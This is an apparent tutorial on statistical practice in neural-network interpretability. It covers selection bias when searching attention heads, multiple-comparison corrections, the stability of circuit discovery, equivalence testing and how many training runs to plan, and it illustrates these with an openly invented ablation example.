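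Some interventions avoid the problem because nothing has to be matched by hand. A team can ablate an entire layer, or fit a steering vector separately in each network with the same texts and procedure. The claim is then about what the procedure finds. In Bali and colleagues' experiments, the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the attention heads were. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads more stable.

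The rule for matching should not use the effect the team wants to measure. If the team picks the head in each network whose ablation lowers the logit difference most, every network will have a match, and the average drop will be too large. Matching by attention patterns, on prompts that the ablation experiment doesn't use, avoids this.

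## When the component was found by searching

If a team ablates every head in a network and reports the one with the largest measured effect, that measurement probably overestimates the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs because each measured effect is a true effect plus an error, and the head with the largest measured effect tends to be one whose error made its effect look larger.

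GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose ablating any one of them has no effect on average, so the measured effects are pure error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 144 is about 2.6 standard errors on average. With the standard error of 0.12 from the invented example, the top head would seem to lower the logit difference by 0.32, and its usual 95% interval would run from 0.08 to 0.55. In 97% of such searches, at least one head would have an interval entirely above zero. Ranking the heads by the absolute size of their effects raises the expected maximum to nearly 2.9 standard errors, because large negative errors then count as well as large positive ones.

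The bias is smaller when some heads really do matter. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best-measured of $K$ candidates overstates its true effect, on average:

$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects across candidates, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values, which is 2.63 for 144 heads. The table below uses invented true drops for the heads, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.36. Each head's drop varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.2.

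| Prompts | Standard error | Average measured drop of the top head | Average true drop of that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With 10 prompts, the top head's true effect is less than half its measured effect, but the bias is negligible with 1,000. The bias also shrinks if one head is far ahead of the rest, since that head would be selected whatever the errors were. In network A, the drop of 0.7 is nearly six standard errors, so a search through 144 heads with no effect would almost never produce a drop that large.

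Reporting only effects that pass a threshold biases estimates in the same way as a search. In an example from the same paper, a candidate has a true effect of minus one standard error, and researchers accept it only if its measured effect is positive. When they accept it, the measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. A team that tests a single head but writes it up only if the result is significant has the same problem.

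### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to search with one set of prompts and estimate the final effect on another. The errors that helped a head get selected don't carry over to independent prompts, so the new estimate is unbiased for that head and the ordinary interval applies. But splitting 100 prompts in half raises the standard error of the final estimate from 0.12 to 0.17 and makes the search less reliable. This hardly matters when a template can generate thousands of prompts, but it does when data are scarce. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) searched clinical trial data for patient characteristics linked to the effect of a treatment, and had 259 observations left for the final estimates. Only one selected characteristic had an interval that excluded zero, and the other estimates were all less than half the size that the sample could reliably detect.

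Held-out prompts should differ from the search prompts in whatever way the claim covers. For a claim about a kind of sentence, that means holding out whole templates. Held-out data can't determine which search to run, however. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tested heads that supposedly drive biased answers on 80 held-out questions and compared them with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The selection method could be read in two ways, and the two resulting sets of ten heads shared only two heads.

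Another remedy uses all the prompts for both steps and widens the intervals. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of candidates. The chance that all 144 intervals contain their true values is then at least 95%, so the winner's interval has at least that chance too. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.58, and network A's interval of 0.46 to 0.94 becomes 0.27 to 1.13. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. For the 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, it is about 4.8, although the normal approximation is less trustworthy that far into the tails. The correction leaves the estimate too high. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates beside the corrected intervals, so that readers can see how much the selection matters.

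Bonferroni is strict if the aim is a list of promising heads. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false findings among the results it flags. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\dfrac{k}{m}$

and flags the first $k$ results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied it to 18 tests, covering three kinds of intervention in six models, and 14 remained significant. The limit holds on average over repeated experiments, which is easy to forget. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the same rate when testing features of a network's activations against labels, and suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. The share in that particular list could be higher.

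A bootstrap can also account for the search, but only if it repeats it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), which concerns choosing between language models, points out that a bootstrap with the selected model held fixed does not solve the selection problem. The same applies to a selected head. To repeat the search, the team resamples the prompts, finds the top head again, and records which head it is. If the team has saved every head's effect on every prompt, it can do this by averaging the saved values again, without running the network. A head that ranks first in 95% of the resamples is a secure choice, while one that ranks first in 20% may have been selected because of the particular prompts used.

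Repeating the search doesn't remove the bias by itself, because chance also inflates the effect of the head selected in each draw. The team can estimate the bias by comparing each selected head's effect in the draw with its effect in the original data, then subtract the average difference. If no head has a true effect, this removes only about 1.9 of the 2.6 standard errors of bias. It is better to measure each selected head on the prompts left out of its draw, typically about 37% of them. This gives the average effect of whichever head the search picks, which may not apply to the one head named in the paper.

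### Searching for a whole circuit

Searching for a circuit means deciding which of thousands of components to include, all at once. Méloux and colleagues tested how much the result changes when the data or the settings change. They used the language models GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were completing the sentences about John and Mary, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and choosing a later year.

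Measuring every connection exactly takes a separate run of the network for each connection and prompt, so most researchers use an approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation between a clean prompt and a corrupted one by the gradient, which is the rate at which the outcome responds to a small change in that activation. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The search then averages the scores over prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections.

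Méloux and colleagues first computed exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then ran the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, on new data sets from the same generators, and on paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with connections $E_1$ and $E_2$ by the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

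$J = \dfrac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$

The circuit error below is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average overlap, same five cases | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| New data sets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The third column is recalculated from the detailed results. The published averages cover eight combinations of model and task for the first two rows but only five for the paraphrase row, which leaves out verb agreement. Using the same five combinations for every row makes the bootstrap circuits look even less stable.

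Changing the search settings while keeping the data fixed also had a large effect. In the instruction-trained Llama model, two versions of the search for the later-year task found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared three connections (an overlap of 0.086). Their errors were almost identical, at 0.20 and 0.19.

Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting the overlap between bootstrap circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight cases meets this criterion, a circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 small that consists of a single connection.

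A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits of $k$ connections differ in one, their overlap is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. That is 0.90 for 20 connections but 0.75 for seven, so a circuit of seven fails if the circuits found from a typical pair of samples differ in one connection. Several of the Llama circuits for the sentences about John and Mary were about that size.

### How much of the instability is noise

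The large spread across prompts explains the low overlap less directly than it seems to, because a circuit depends on scores averaged over prompts. If the standard deviation of a connection's score is half its mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. For the noisier EAP scores, whose standard deviation is about equal to the mean, the standard error is 10%. Errors of this size would rarely push a strong connection out of the circuit.

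Resampling the data can easily change which connections fall just above the cut-off. Suppose a circuit has room for 20 connections. Ten always qualify, and the other ten places go to a random ten of 20 candidates with nearly equal scores. Two such circuits share 15 connections on average, out of about 25 that appear in either, so their overlap is about 0.6. That is close to the published bootstrap average, even though half of each circuit never changes and the rest differs only because of near-ties.

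Some evidence suggests that circuits share a stable core of connections. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly found that connections shared across types of input were much more stable between samples than those specific to one type. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes running the search under many settings and reporting how often each connection appears. These frequencies are more informative than a single overlap, but they depend on which settings the researcher tries.

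Although bootstrap samples repeat prompts, the averages from two of them should differ about as much as those from two new data sets of the same size. Circuits from new data should therefore overlap no more than circuits from bootstrap samples, but the overlap was 0.79 with new data and 0.56 with bootstrap samples. If the new data sets were larger, that could explain part of the gap. The circuit errors suggest that something else differed too, since the average error for the sentences about John and Mary in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new data. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but this comparison is weak evidence for that.

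A circuit with an error of 0.66 also explains very little, because it disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts. If circuits like that differ from each other, it may only show that the search failed.

The approximation could also be at fault, since averaging over more prompts does not remove a consistent error in the gradients. Still, the approximation seems to work well for finding important heads in at least one large model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared it with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B, and the top 20, 50 and 150 heads from the two methods overlapped by 90% to 95%. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the methods agreed much less on the order of the weaker heads, which are the ones near a cut-off.

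### When several circuits are equally good

Low overlap may also be a correct finding. If a network has two routes to the same answer, either could pass as the circuit, and small changes in the data would determine which one the search returns. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's accuracy if their contributions to the output are nearly equal on every prompt. The proof assumes that such a pair exists, so whether real networks contain one has to be tested empirically.

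Yavuz offers some evidence that they do. Yavuz tested every subset of a selected group of neurons in trained language models instead of relying on a search. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Méloux and colleagues say the instability they found is consistent with several equally good circuits but doesn't prove that they exist, since some of the instability may come from finite samples or approximation error. More experiments could separate these explanations. If sampling noise is the cause, the overlap should rise as the number of prompts grows. If the cut-off is the cause, the connections that appear in only some of the circuits should have nearly equal scores. If there are several good circuits, the overlap should stay low even with plenty of data, and each circuit should reproduce the behaviour on held-out prompts.

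The last test needs a standard for how much two scores can differ by chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) draws two bootstrap samples from a 200-prompt test set, scores the same circuit on both, and repeats this 2,000 times. Its standard is the 95th percentile of the differences. For the sequence-completion tasks, this was 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points, so smaller gaps between two circuits on those tasks could easily be noise.

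### More stable scores and different templates

Wu and colleagues argue that a better score reduces the variation from resampling. For an activation $a$, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in $a$ by the average gradient of the outcome $M$ over $K$ steps. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in $a$ during that step:

$\text{EAP-IG} = \dfrac{a^K - a^0}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \dfrac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \dfrac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$

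Suppose the gradient is 1 in the first half of the steps and 0 in the second, and the activation changes by 2, all in the second half. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, even though the activation changed only when the outcome was not sensitive to it, whereas CEAP gives 0. Wu and colleagues prove that when the outcome is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their patching effects, while EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

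To compare CEAP with EAP-IG, researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000, used each method to search for a circuit on each set, and compared each method's four circuits in pairs. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful. Better scoring can therefore remove some of the instability across prompt sets.

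Rephrasing was a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits were also template-specific in the other tasks. Since a task can be phrased in countless ways, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. In one case, patching a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on a different prompt.

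This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found with paraphrases, because the two experiments measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole data sets before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Some of Wu and colleagues' templates also differ in grammar as well as wording. "The keys next to the cabinets" and "The keys said the cabinets" have the same kind of ending but different grammar, so a network might reasonably handle them differently. It is therefore safest to treat a result from a single template as applying only to that template.

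### What Certified Circuits guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) build stability into the search. They delete each example at random with a fixed probability, search the remaining data, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if it appears in reliably more than a set share of the searches, such as 95%. This handles near-ties at the cut-off by leaving out components that the searches include inconsistently.

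As with held-out data, the procedure uses one set of random deletions to propose whether to include each component and a fresh set to test that proposal, with a Bonferroni correction over all components. Correcting for 3,840 components at once only about doubles the minimum number of deletions needed. Saving the scores for each image cuts the time for 1,000 searches from about 1,007 seconds to 2.4.

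The resulting guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, no certified decision would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples and repeated the procedure. With deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$,

$r = \left\lfloor \dfrac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the main image experiments, $p$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95, so the guarantee covers a change to one of 50 images. In GPT-2 small it covers up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but that requires a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves one prompt per search on average. Such a circuit contains connections that matter on nearly every prompt by itself, which is a different criterion from having a large average effect.

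The paper's most striking figure is an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits. It comes from running the certification 40 times for each of 100 image classes, with new random deletions but the same images and trained network. It therefore reflects only variation from the random deletions, not from new images, prompts or training seeds, so it can't be compared with the bootstrap overlap of 0.56. Using more deletions would tend to raise the 0.973 figure without any new data. A more relevant test repeated the search on different kinds of images of the same classes. In that test, the certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones, although both varied widely on one of the four image sets.

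In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits kept perfect accuracy on held-out prompts with 38% to 75% fewer connections than EAP-IG needed. These reductions are probably somewhat overstated, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of threshold and deletion probability for each task and reported the best. In the main image test, they also measured accuracy on the same images they had used to find the circuits.

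### Searching a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found significant activity in its brain, because it tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that interpretability methods can make similar mistakes. It reviews studies in which several methods, including circuit searches, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

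One proposed control repeats the whole analysis on copies of the network with new random weights. If the trained network's result is no better than what the same analysis finds in the copies, the result is not evidence of anything the network learned. Unlike ablating random heads, this control randomizes the network itself. It also accounts for selection, because every copy gets the same search. Each copy requires one extra search but no training.

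In their own examples, they trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT and of 20 randomised copies. The probes on BERT beat guessing at every layer, with large effect sizes, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the randomised copies at any layer. When the probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, BERT's middle layers did give significantly better results than the randomised copies, but the effects were much smaller than the comparison with guessing had suggested.

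Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call this a very low bar. It is even lower for an ablation, because a network with random weights has hardly any preference between "Mary" and "John", so there is almost no behaviour to remove. A stricter control repeats the search on the trained network for an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components recurred across examples of one task, and that ablating them did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size. But the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same blocks, so a circuit can be stable and important without being specific to the behaviour the researcher set out to explain.

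## Planning the number of runs and claiming no effect

In the invented example, the 95% interval over the three networks is −0.04 to 2.24. It includes zero, but it also includes drops of more than half of the original 4.0, so we can't conclude that the head is irrelevant.

Many researchers treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all based the claim on a non-significant result. Behbahani and colleagues are more careful. When they added hands and forearms to artificial training images, their waste detector's score changed by 0.034, with an interval of −0.063 to 0.199, and they conclude only that the data do not support a reliable effect.

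### Testing for a negligible effect

To show that an effect is too small to matter, a researcher needs an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would still count as negligible. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because an effect of 0.0001 logits would produce practically the same data as an effect of zero.

The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. For a mean effect $\bar D$ with standard error $SE$, it works as follows:

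1. Fix a margin $\delta$ before collecting the data.
2. Test whether the true effect could be $-\delta$ or lower, using $(\bar D + \delta)/SE$.
3. Test whether it could be $\delta$ or higher, using $(\bar D - \delta)/SE$.
4. Call the effect negligible only if both tests reject at the 5% level. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure.

Suppose the team fixes a margin of 0.25 logits and then ablates a second head in network A. Over 100 prompts, the mean drop is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.12. The two statistics are 0.29/0.12 = 2.42 and −0.21/0.12 = −1.75. Both are further from zero than the critical value of 1.66, and the larger p-value is 0.04. The average effect of ablating this head in network A is therefore negligible by the team's standard.

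Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ gives the same answer as two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the interval. The true effect can't be both above $\delta$ and below $-\delta$, so the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence stays at 5%, and a 95% interval would be stricter than necessary.

Comparing the 90% interval with the margin and the 95% interval with zero gives four possible conclusions. The invented results below all use a margin of 0.25.

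| Ablation | Mean drop | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head, network A, 100 prompts | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.90 | Real and not negligible |
| Second head, network A, 100 prompts | 0.04 | −0.20 to 0.28 | −0.16 to 0.24 | Negligible |
| Second head, network A, 10,000 prompts | 0.04 | 0.016 to 0.064 | 0.020 to 0.060 | Real but negligible |
| Second head, three networks | 0.04 | −1.10 to 1.18 | −0.73 to 0.81 | Undetermined |

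The last row assumes that the second head's effect varies between networks as much as the original head's, with a standard deviation of 0.458. The mean drop is the same as in the two rows above, but the claim is now about the network design, and three networks are too few to support it.

Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning 25 BERT models on a language task. Accuracy differed by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero but lies well within their margin of one point, so the effect is real but negligible.

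### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest effect that would change a decision or a theory. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give an example from physiology in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. A drug halves a muscle's force, and acidification could be the cause if pH changed by about 0.3 units. If the measured change lies within a margin of 0.1, acidification is not a sufficient explanation. The same reasoning applies to a head that supposedly accounts for a drop of 1.1 logits. If ablating the head changes the logit difference by less than 0.25, the head does not account for the drop.

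Controls can also help set the margin for claiming no effect. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) expresses effects as a percentage of the largest effect possible in its set-up. Controls that should have had no effect gave values of up to 1.44%, allowing for error, and the weakest mechanism that counted as real gave 5.93%. The paper used a margin of 2%, which lies between these values. For logits, the margin should also be well above the numerical noise floor.

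When a margin has no theoretical or practical basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. Knopov and Shvai reject this fallback and treat the margin as a judgement about practical consequences. Their position suits network experiments better, because with three networks like those in the example, the fallback would give a margin of more than one logit, about as large as the effect of the original head.

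Some researchers avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one their data would support, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a test with more than 11,000 paired trials, where even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. For the second head in three networks, the smallest supported margin is 0.81 logits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these values exclusion bounds because they show which effects the data rule out, but not whether the remaining effects are negligible. They are a good choice when readers may disagree about the margin.

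### Null results that come too easily

An effect can fall within the margin because the outcome measure is too coarse to detect it. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the measured change in generated text was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases after an intervention on Qwen3-1.7B. The model used greedy decoding, and the intervention was rarely strong enough to change which token ranked highest. The interval of 0 to 0 would lie inside any margin, but the paper attributes it to the coarse measure and does not claim equivalence. A logit difference would have detected smaller changes.

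A mean close to zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. If ablating a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average will fall inside any margin given enough prompts. The standard deviation of the per-prompt effects, about 1 in this case, shows how much they vary. Other heads may also compensate for the ablated one, so a negligible effect shows that the network can do without the head, but not that the head normally contributes nothing.

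### How many runs equivalence takes

Even if the true effect is zero, the estimate will be slightly off, and the whole 90% interval around it has to fit inside the margin. With a known standard error and normally distributed estimates, the probability of this is

$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) - 1$

For an 80% chance, the margin has to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors. When a researcher compares two training methods with $n$ runs each, the standard error is $\sqrt{2s^2/n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs of one method. Solving for $n$ gives Knopov and Shvai's formula:

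$n \ge \dfrac{2s^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2}$

Here $\alpha$ is the error rate of each one-sided test, $\pi$ is the target probability of establishing equivalence, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\pi = 0.8$, the formula gives about $17.1\,s^2/\delta^2$ runs per method.

An ablation compares each network with itself, so there is only one set of differences and the factor of 2 disappears:

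$n \ge \dfrac{s^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2})^2}{\delta^2} \approx \dfrac{8.56\,s^2}{\delta^2}$

In this version, $s$ is the standard deviation, across networks, of each network's mean effect. Halving the margin quadruples the number of networks needed, because the margin is squared.

If every network runs the same prompts and the claim is about those prompts, $s$ already includes all the relevant noise. Adding a separate variance for the choice of prompts can considerably increase the planned number of runs. Knopov and Shvai calculate that this mistake would raise the requirement on one sentiment task from 5 runs per method to 20.

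### The case study of two runs per method

Knopov and Shvai developed the formula after Knopov compared two ways of training an image model and got an inconclusive result. The average AUROCs differed by 0.006. The equivalence margin was 0.01, because a smaller gain would not justify the new method's added complexity, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33.

In a simulation matched to the observed variation, with no true difference between the methods, an experiment with two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of establishing it required 12 runs per method, or 45 with a margin of 0.005. If the true difference were the observed 0.006, 12 runs per method at the original margin would establish equivalence only 36% of the time, and an 80% chance would require about 42.

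The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Allowing for the error in that estimate, the required number could be anything from 4 to 3,542 runs per method. A stricter calculation, which assumes both methods vary equally, still gives a range of 4 to about 430.

Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by fresh runs for the final test. They tried this on the collection of 1,000 small image classifiers, using five pilot runs per method and aiming for an 80% success rate. The rate was only 60% to 66%, depending on the margin, because two thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed. Planning with a more cautious estimate of the variance, the 80% upper confidence bound from the pilot, raised the rate to 78% to 80% but required about 50% more runs.

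A small sample of runs often includes no rare failures, so a researcher could conclude that two methods are equivalent even though one of them sometimes collapses.

### Planning the invented experiment

Suppose the team wants to show that the second head's average effect over all networks of this design is within 0.25 logits of zero. If its standard deviation between networks is 0.458, the formula gives

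$n \ge \dfrac{8.56 \times 0.458^2}{0.25^2} = 28.8$

or 29 networks. Replacing the normal distribution with the t distribution raises this to 31. A margin of 0.5 would need 8 networks by the normal approximation, and a margin of 0.1 would need 180. With the three networks the team has, the chance of certifying equivalence at 0.25 is about 2%, even if the true average effect is zero.

Like the case study, the plan relies on only three networks. Their standard deviation of 0.458 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.24 to 2.88, so the number of networks needed could be anywhere from 8 to more than 1,100. The estimate also comes from the original head. The effect of ablating a head that does very little may vary less between networks, so a pilot should ablate the head that the claim is about.

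### The chance of detecting a real effect

Detecting an effect can take far fewer networks than ruling one out. Suppose the true paired d across networks is 2.40, the value observed in the example. With three networks, the t statistic has to exceed 4.30 for the effect to be detected. Under the noncentral t distribution, this happens only about 59% of the time, even though the standardised effect is very large. A fourth network would raise the power to about 88%.

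If the true effect size is only 1.35, the estimate after Hedges' correction, an experiment with three networks will detect the effect about 27% of the time. Seven networks are needed to reach 80%.

A one-sided test has more power. If the team had committed in advance to predicting a drop, the critical value would be 2.92 and the power at a d of 2.40 would be about 83%. The observed t statistic of 4.16 would then be significant (p = 0.027). Choosing the direction after seeing the results would double the actual false positive rate.

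The sign test avoids the t test's assumption of normality by counting only how many networks show a drop. If drops and rises were equally likely, the probability that all $n$ networks would agree in either direction is

$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$

The smallest two-sided p-value a sign test can give is 0.25 with three networks, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. Significance at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least six networks, however large the effect. With exactly six, the effect must have the same direction in all of them. If the intervention causes a drop in 90% of networks of a given design, all six will show one only 53% of the time.

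The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the ranks of the effects' sizes, has the same minimum p-value as the sign test. For a rank test comparing two separate groups of networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 with three networks per group and 0.029 with four. With only three networks, or three per group, neither test can reach p < 0.05, so a non-significant result is not evidence against an effect.

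### When more training is unaffordable

Few teams can train 29 large language models, but small models can be cheap to train. For *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) trained a model with 51 million parameters 24 times, using eight seeds for each of three designs, for $15.58. One design let the network learn to remove the part of each attention head's output that pointed along the value vector the head computes for the current token. This lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.0029 nats. A control design used a fixed arbitrary direction instead and changed the loss by +0.0011 nats (p = 0.197).

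Basavaraj and Kumar write in their abstract that the control "does not differ from baseline", which is too strong. The reported standard deviation implies a 90% interval of about −0.0003 to 0.0025, so the control could have raised the loss by nearly as much as the other design lowered it. But the experiment only needed to show that removing an arbitrary direction doesn't bring the same benefit, and the interval comfortably rules out a benefit that large. They also caution that their result doesn't establish the size or even the direction of the effect in larger models.

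Teams can use public collections of trained networks instead of training their own. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss, which a study of one or two seeds could easily have missed. MultiBERTs provides 25 seeds, but of a different kind of model and at a single size. With ten networks and a standard deviation of 0.458, a team has an 80% chance of showing that an effect is within about 0.47 logits of zero when the true effect is zero. It has a similar chance of detecting an average drop of about the same size.

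Fine-tuning one pretrained model with several seeds is another compromise. The results then apply only to networks fine-tuned from that model.

A team can also narrow its claim to the network it has. For a widely used model, "ablating this head has a negligible effect on these kinds of prompts in this model" may be what people need to know. Trott accepts that such a claim requires no evidence from other networks. But he argues that interpretability research usually aims for general conclusions, and that the shortage of seeds doesn't make those conclusions better supported.

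## Writing up an effect and checking a published one

A team may claim an intervention effect for one network, for three, or for every network of a given design. To judge the claim, readers need to know what the team changed, measured and counted. The table below lists what the report should include.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The component or vector, the positions in the text, and the replacement value or steering strength |
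| Outcome | The measure, its units, and which direction counts as positive |
| Raw effect | The average change, with the value before the intervention |
| Matched control | Its effect in the same units, the number of random draws, and the difference from the real effect |
| Standardised effect, if any | The name of the measure and the standard deviation in its divisor |
| Interval | The level (such as 95%), the method, and the unit it resamples: outputs, prompts, templates or networks |
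| Counts | The number of networks, templates, prompts, and sampled outputs per prompt |
| Selection | How the team found the component, how many candidates it searched, and whether the final prompts were new |
| Per-network values | Every network's effect, if there are fewer than about ten |

A steering strength of 8 means little by itself, because the size of the change to the activation also depends on the length of the steering vector. It helps to report the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation's length. If the effect is a fraction of a logit, the number format (16-bit or 32-bit) belongs in the report too.

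### A weak report of the invented example

Suppose the team sums up its three networks and 100 prompts in one line:

> Ablating the head has a very large effect (d = 2.40, 95% CI 0.96 to 1.24, n = 300).

The team calculated each of these numbers correctly but paired the effect size with the interval for a different quantity. The most obvious sign is that the d of 2.40 lies outside the interval reported with it. That interval is for the raw effect, a mean drop of 1.1 logits, which the line leaves out. The interval for d runs from −0.02 to 4.83.

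The n of 300 doesn't match d either. The team divided by 0.458, the standard deviation of the three networks' mean drops, so this d comes from three observations. A reader could find the mismatch without the data. For 300 independent observations to give an interval with a midpoint of 1.10 and a half-width of 0.14, their standard deviation would have to be about $0.14 \times \sqrt{300}/1.96 = 1.24$. Dividing 1.10 by this gives a paired d of about 0.89, far below 2.40.

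Even as an interval for the raw effect, 0.96 to 1.24 is far too narrow for a claim about the network design, because it treats all 300 drops as independent. Treating each network as one observation gives an interval of −0.04 to 2.24.

Whether the effect is "very large" depends on the standardiser, which the team doesn't name. The same drop gives a d of 0.92 or 0.55 with the other two standardisers, and the small-sample correction alone would lower the d of 2.40 to 1.35.

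The line also omits the type of ablation, the outcome, the starting value of 4.0, any control, and how the team found the head. A reader couldn't tell from it that the drop in network C was more than twice the drop in network A.

### A sound report of the same data

A sound version needs some further invented details. Suppose each of the 100 prompts has its own template, and the team ablates 20 random heads, one at a time, in every network. Their average drop is 0.4 logits in network A, as before, 0.3 in network B and 0.5 in network C. The team could then write:

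> We replaced one attention head's output with its average over 1,000 other prompts, at every position, in three networks that differ only in training seed. We found the head by ablating all 144 heads in network A on separate prompts, and matched it in networks B and C by attention pattern. On 100 new prompts, each from a different template, the ablation lowered the logit difference (correct name minus wrong name) by 1.1 on average, from 4.0 to 2.9. The 95% t interval over the three networks is −0.04 to 2.24. This interval accounts for variation across training seeds but not across prompts. Ablating a random head (20 per network) lowered the logit difference by 0.4 on average, which is 0.7 less than ablating the chosen head did (95% t interval −0.29 to 1.69, also over the three networks). Dividing the 1.1 drop by the intact networks' standard deviation across prompts, 2.0, gives a Glass's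 delta of 0.55.

| Network | Intact | Ablated | Drop (95% interval over prompts) | Average drop, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 (0.46 to 0.94) | 0.4 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 (0.76 to 1.24) | 0.3 |
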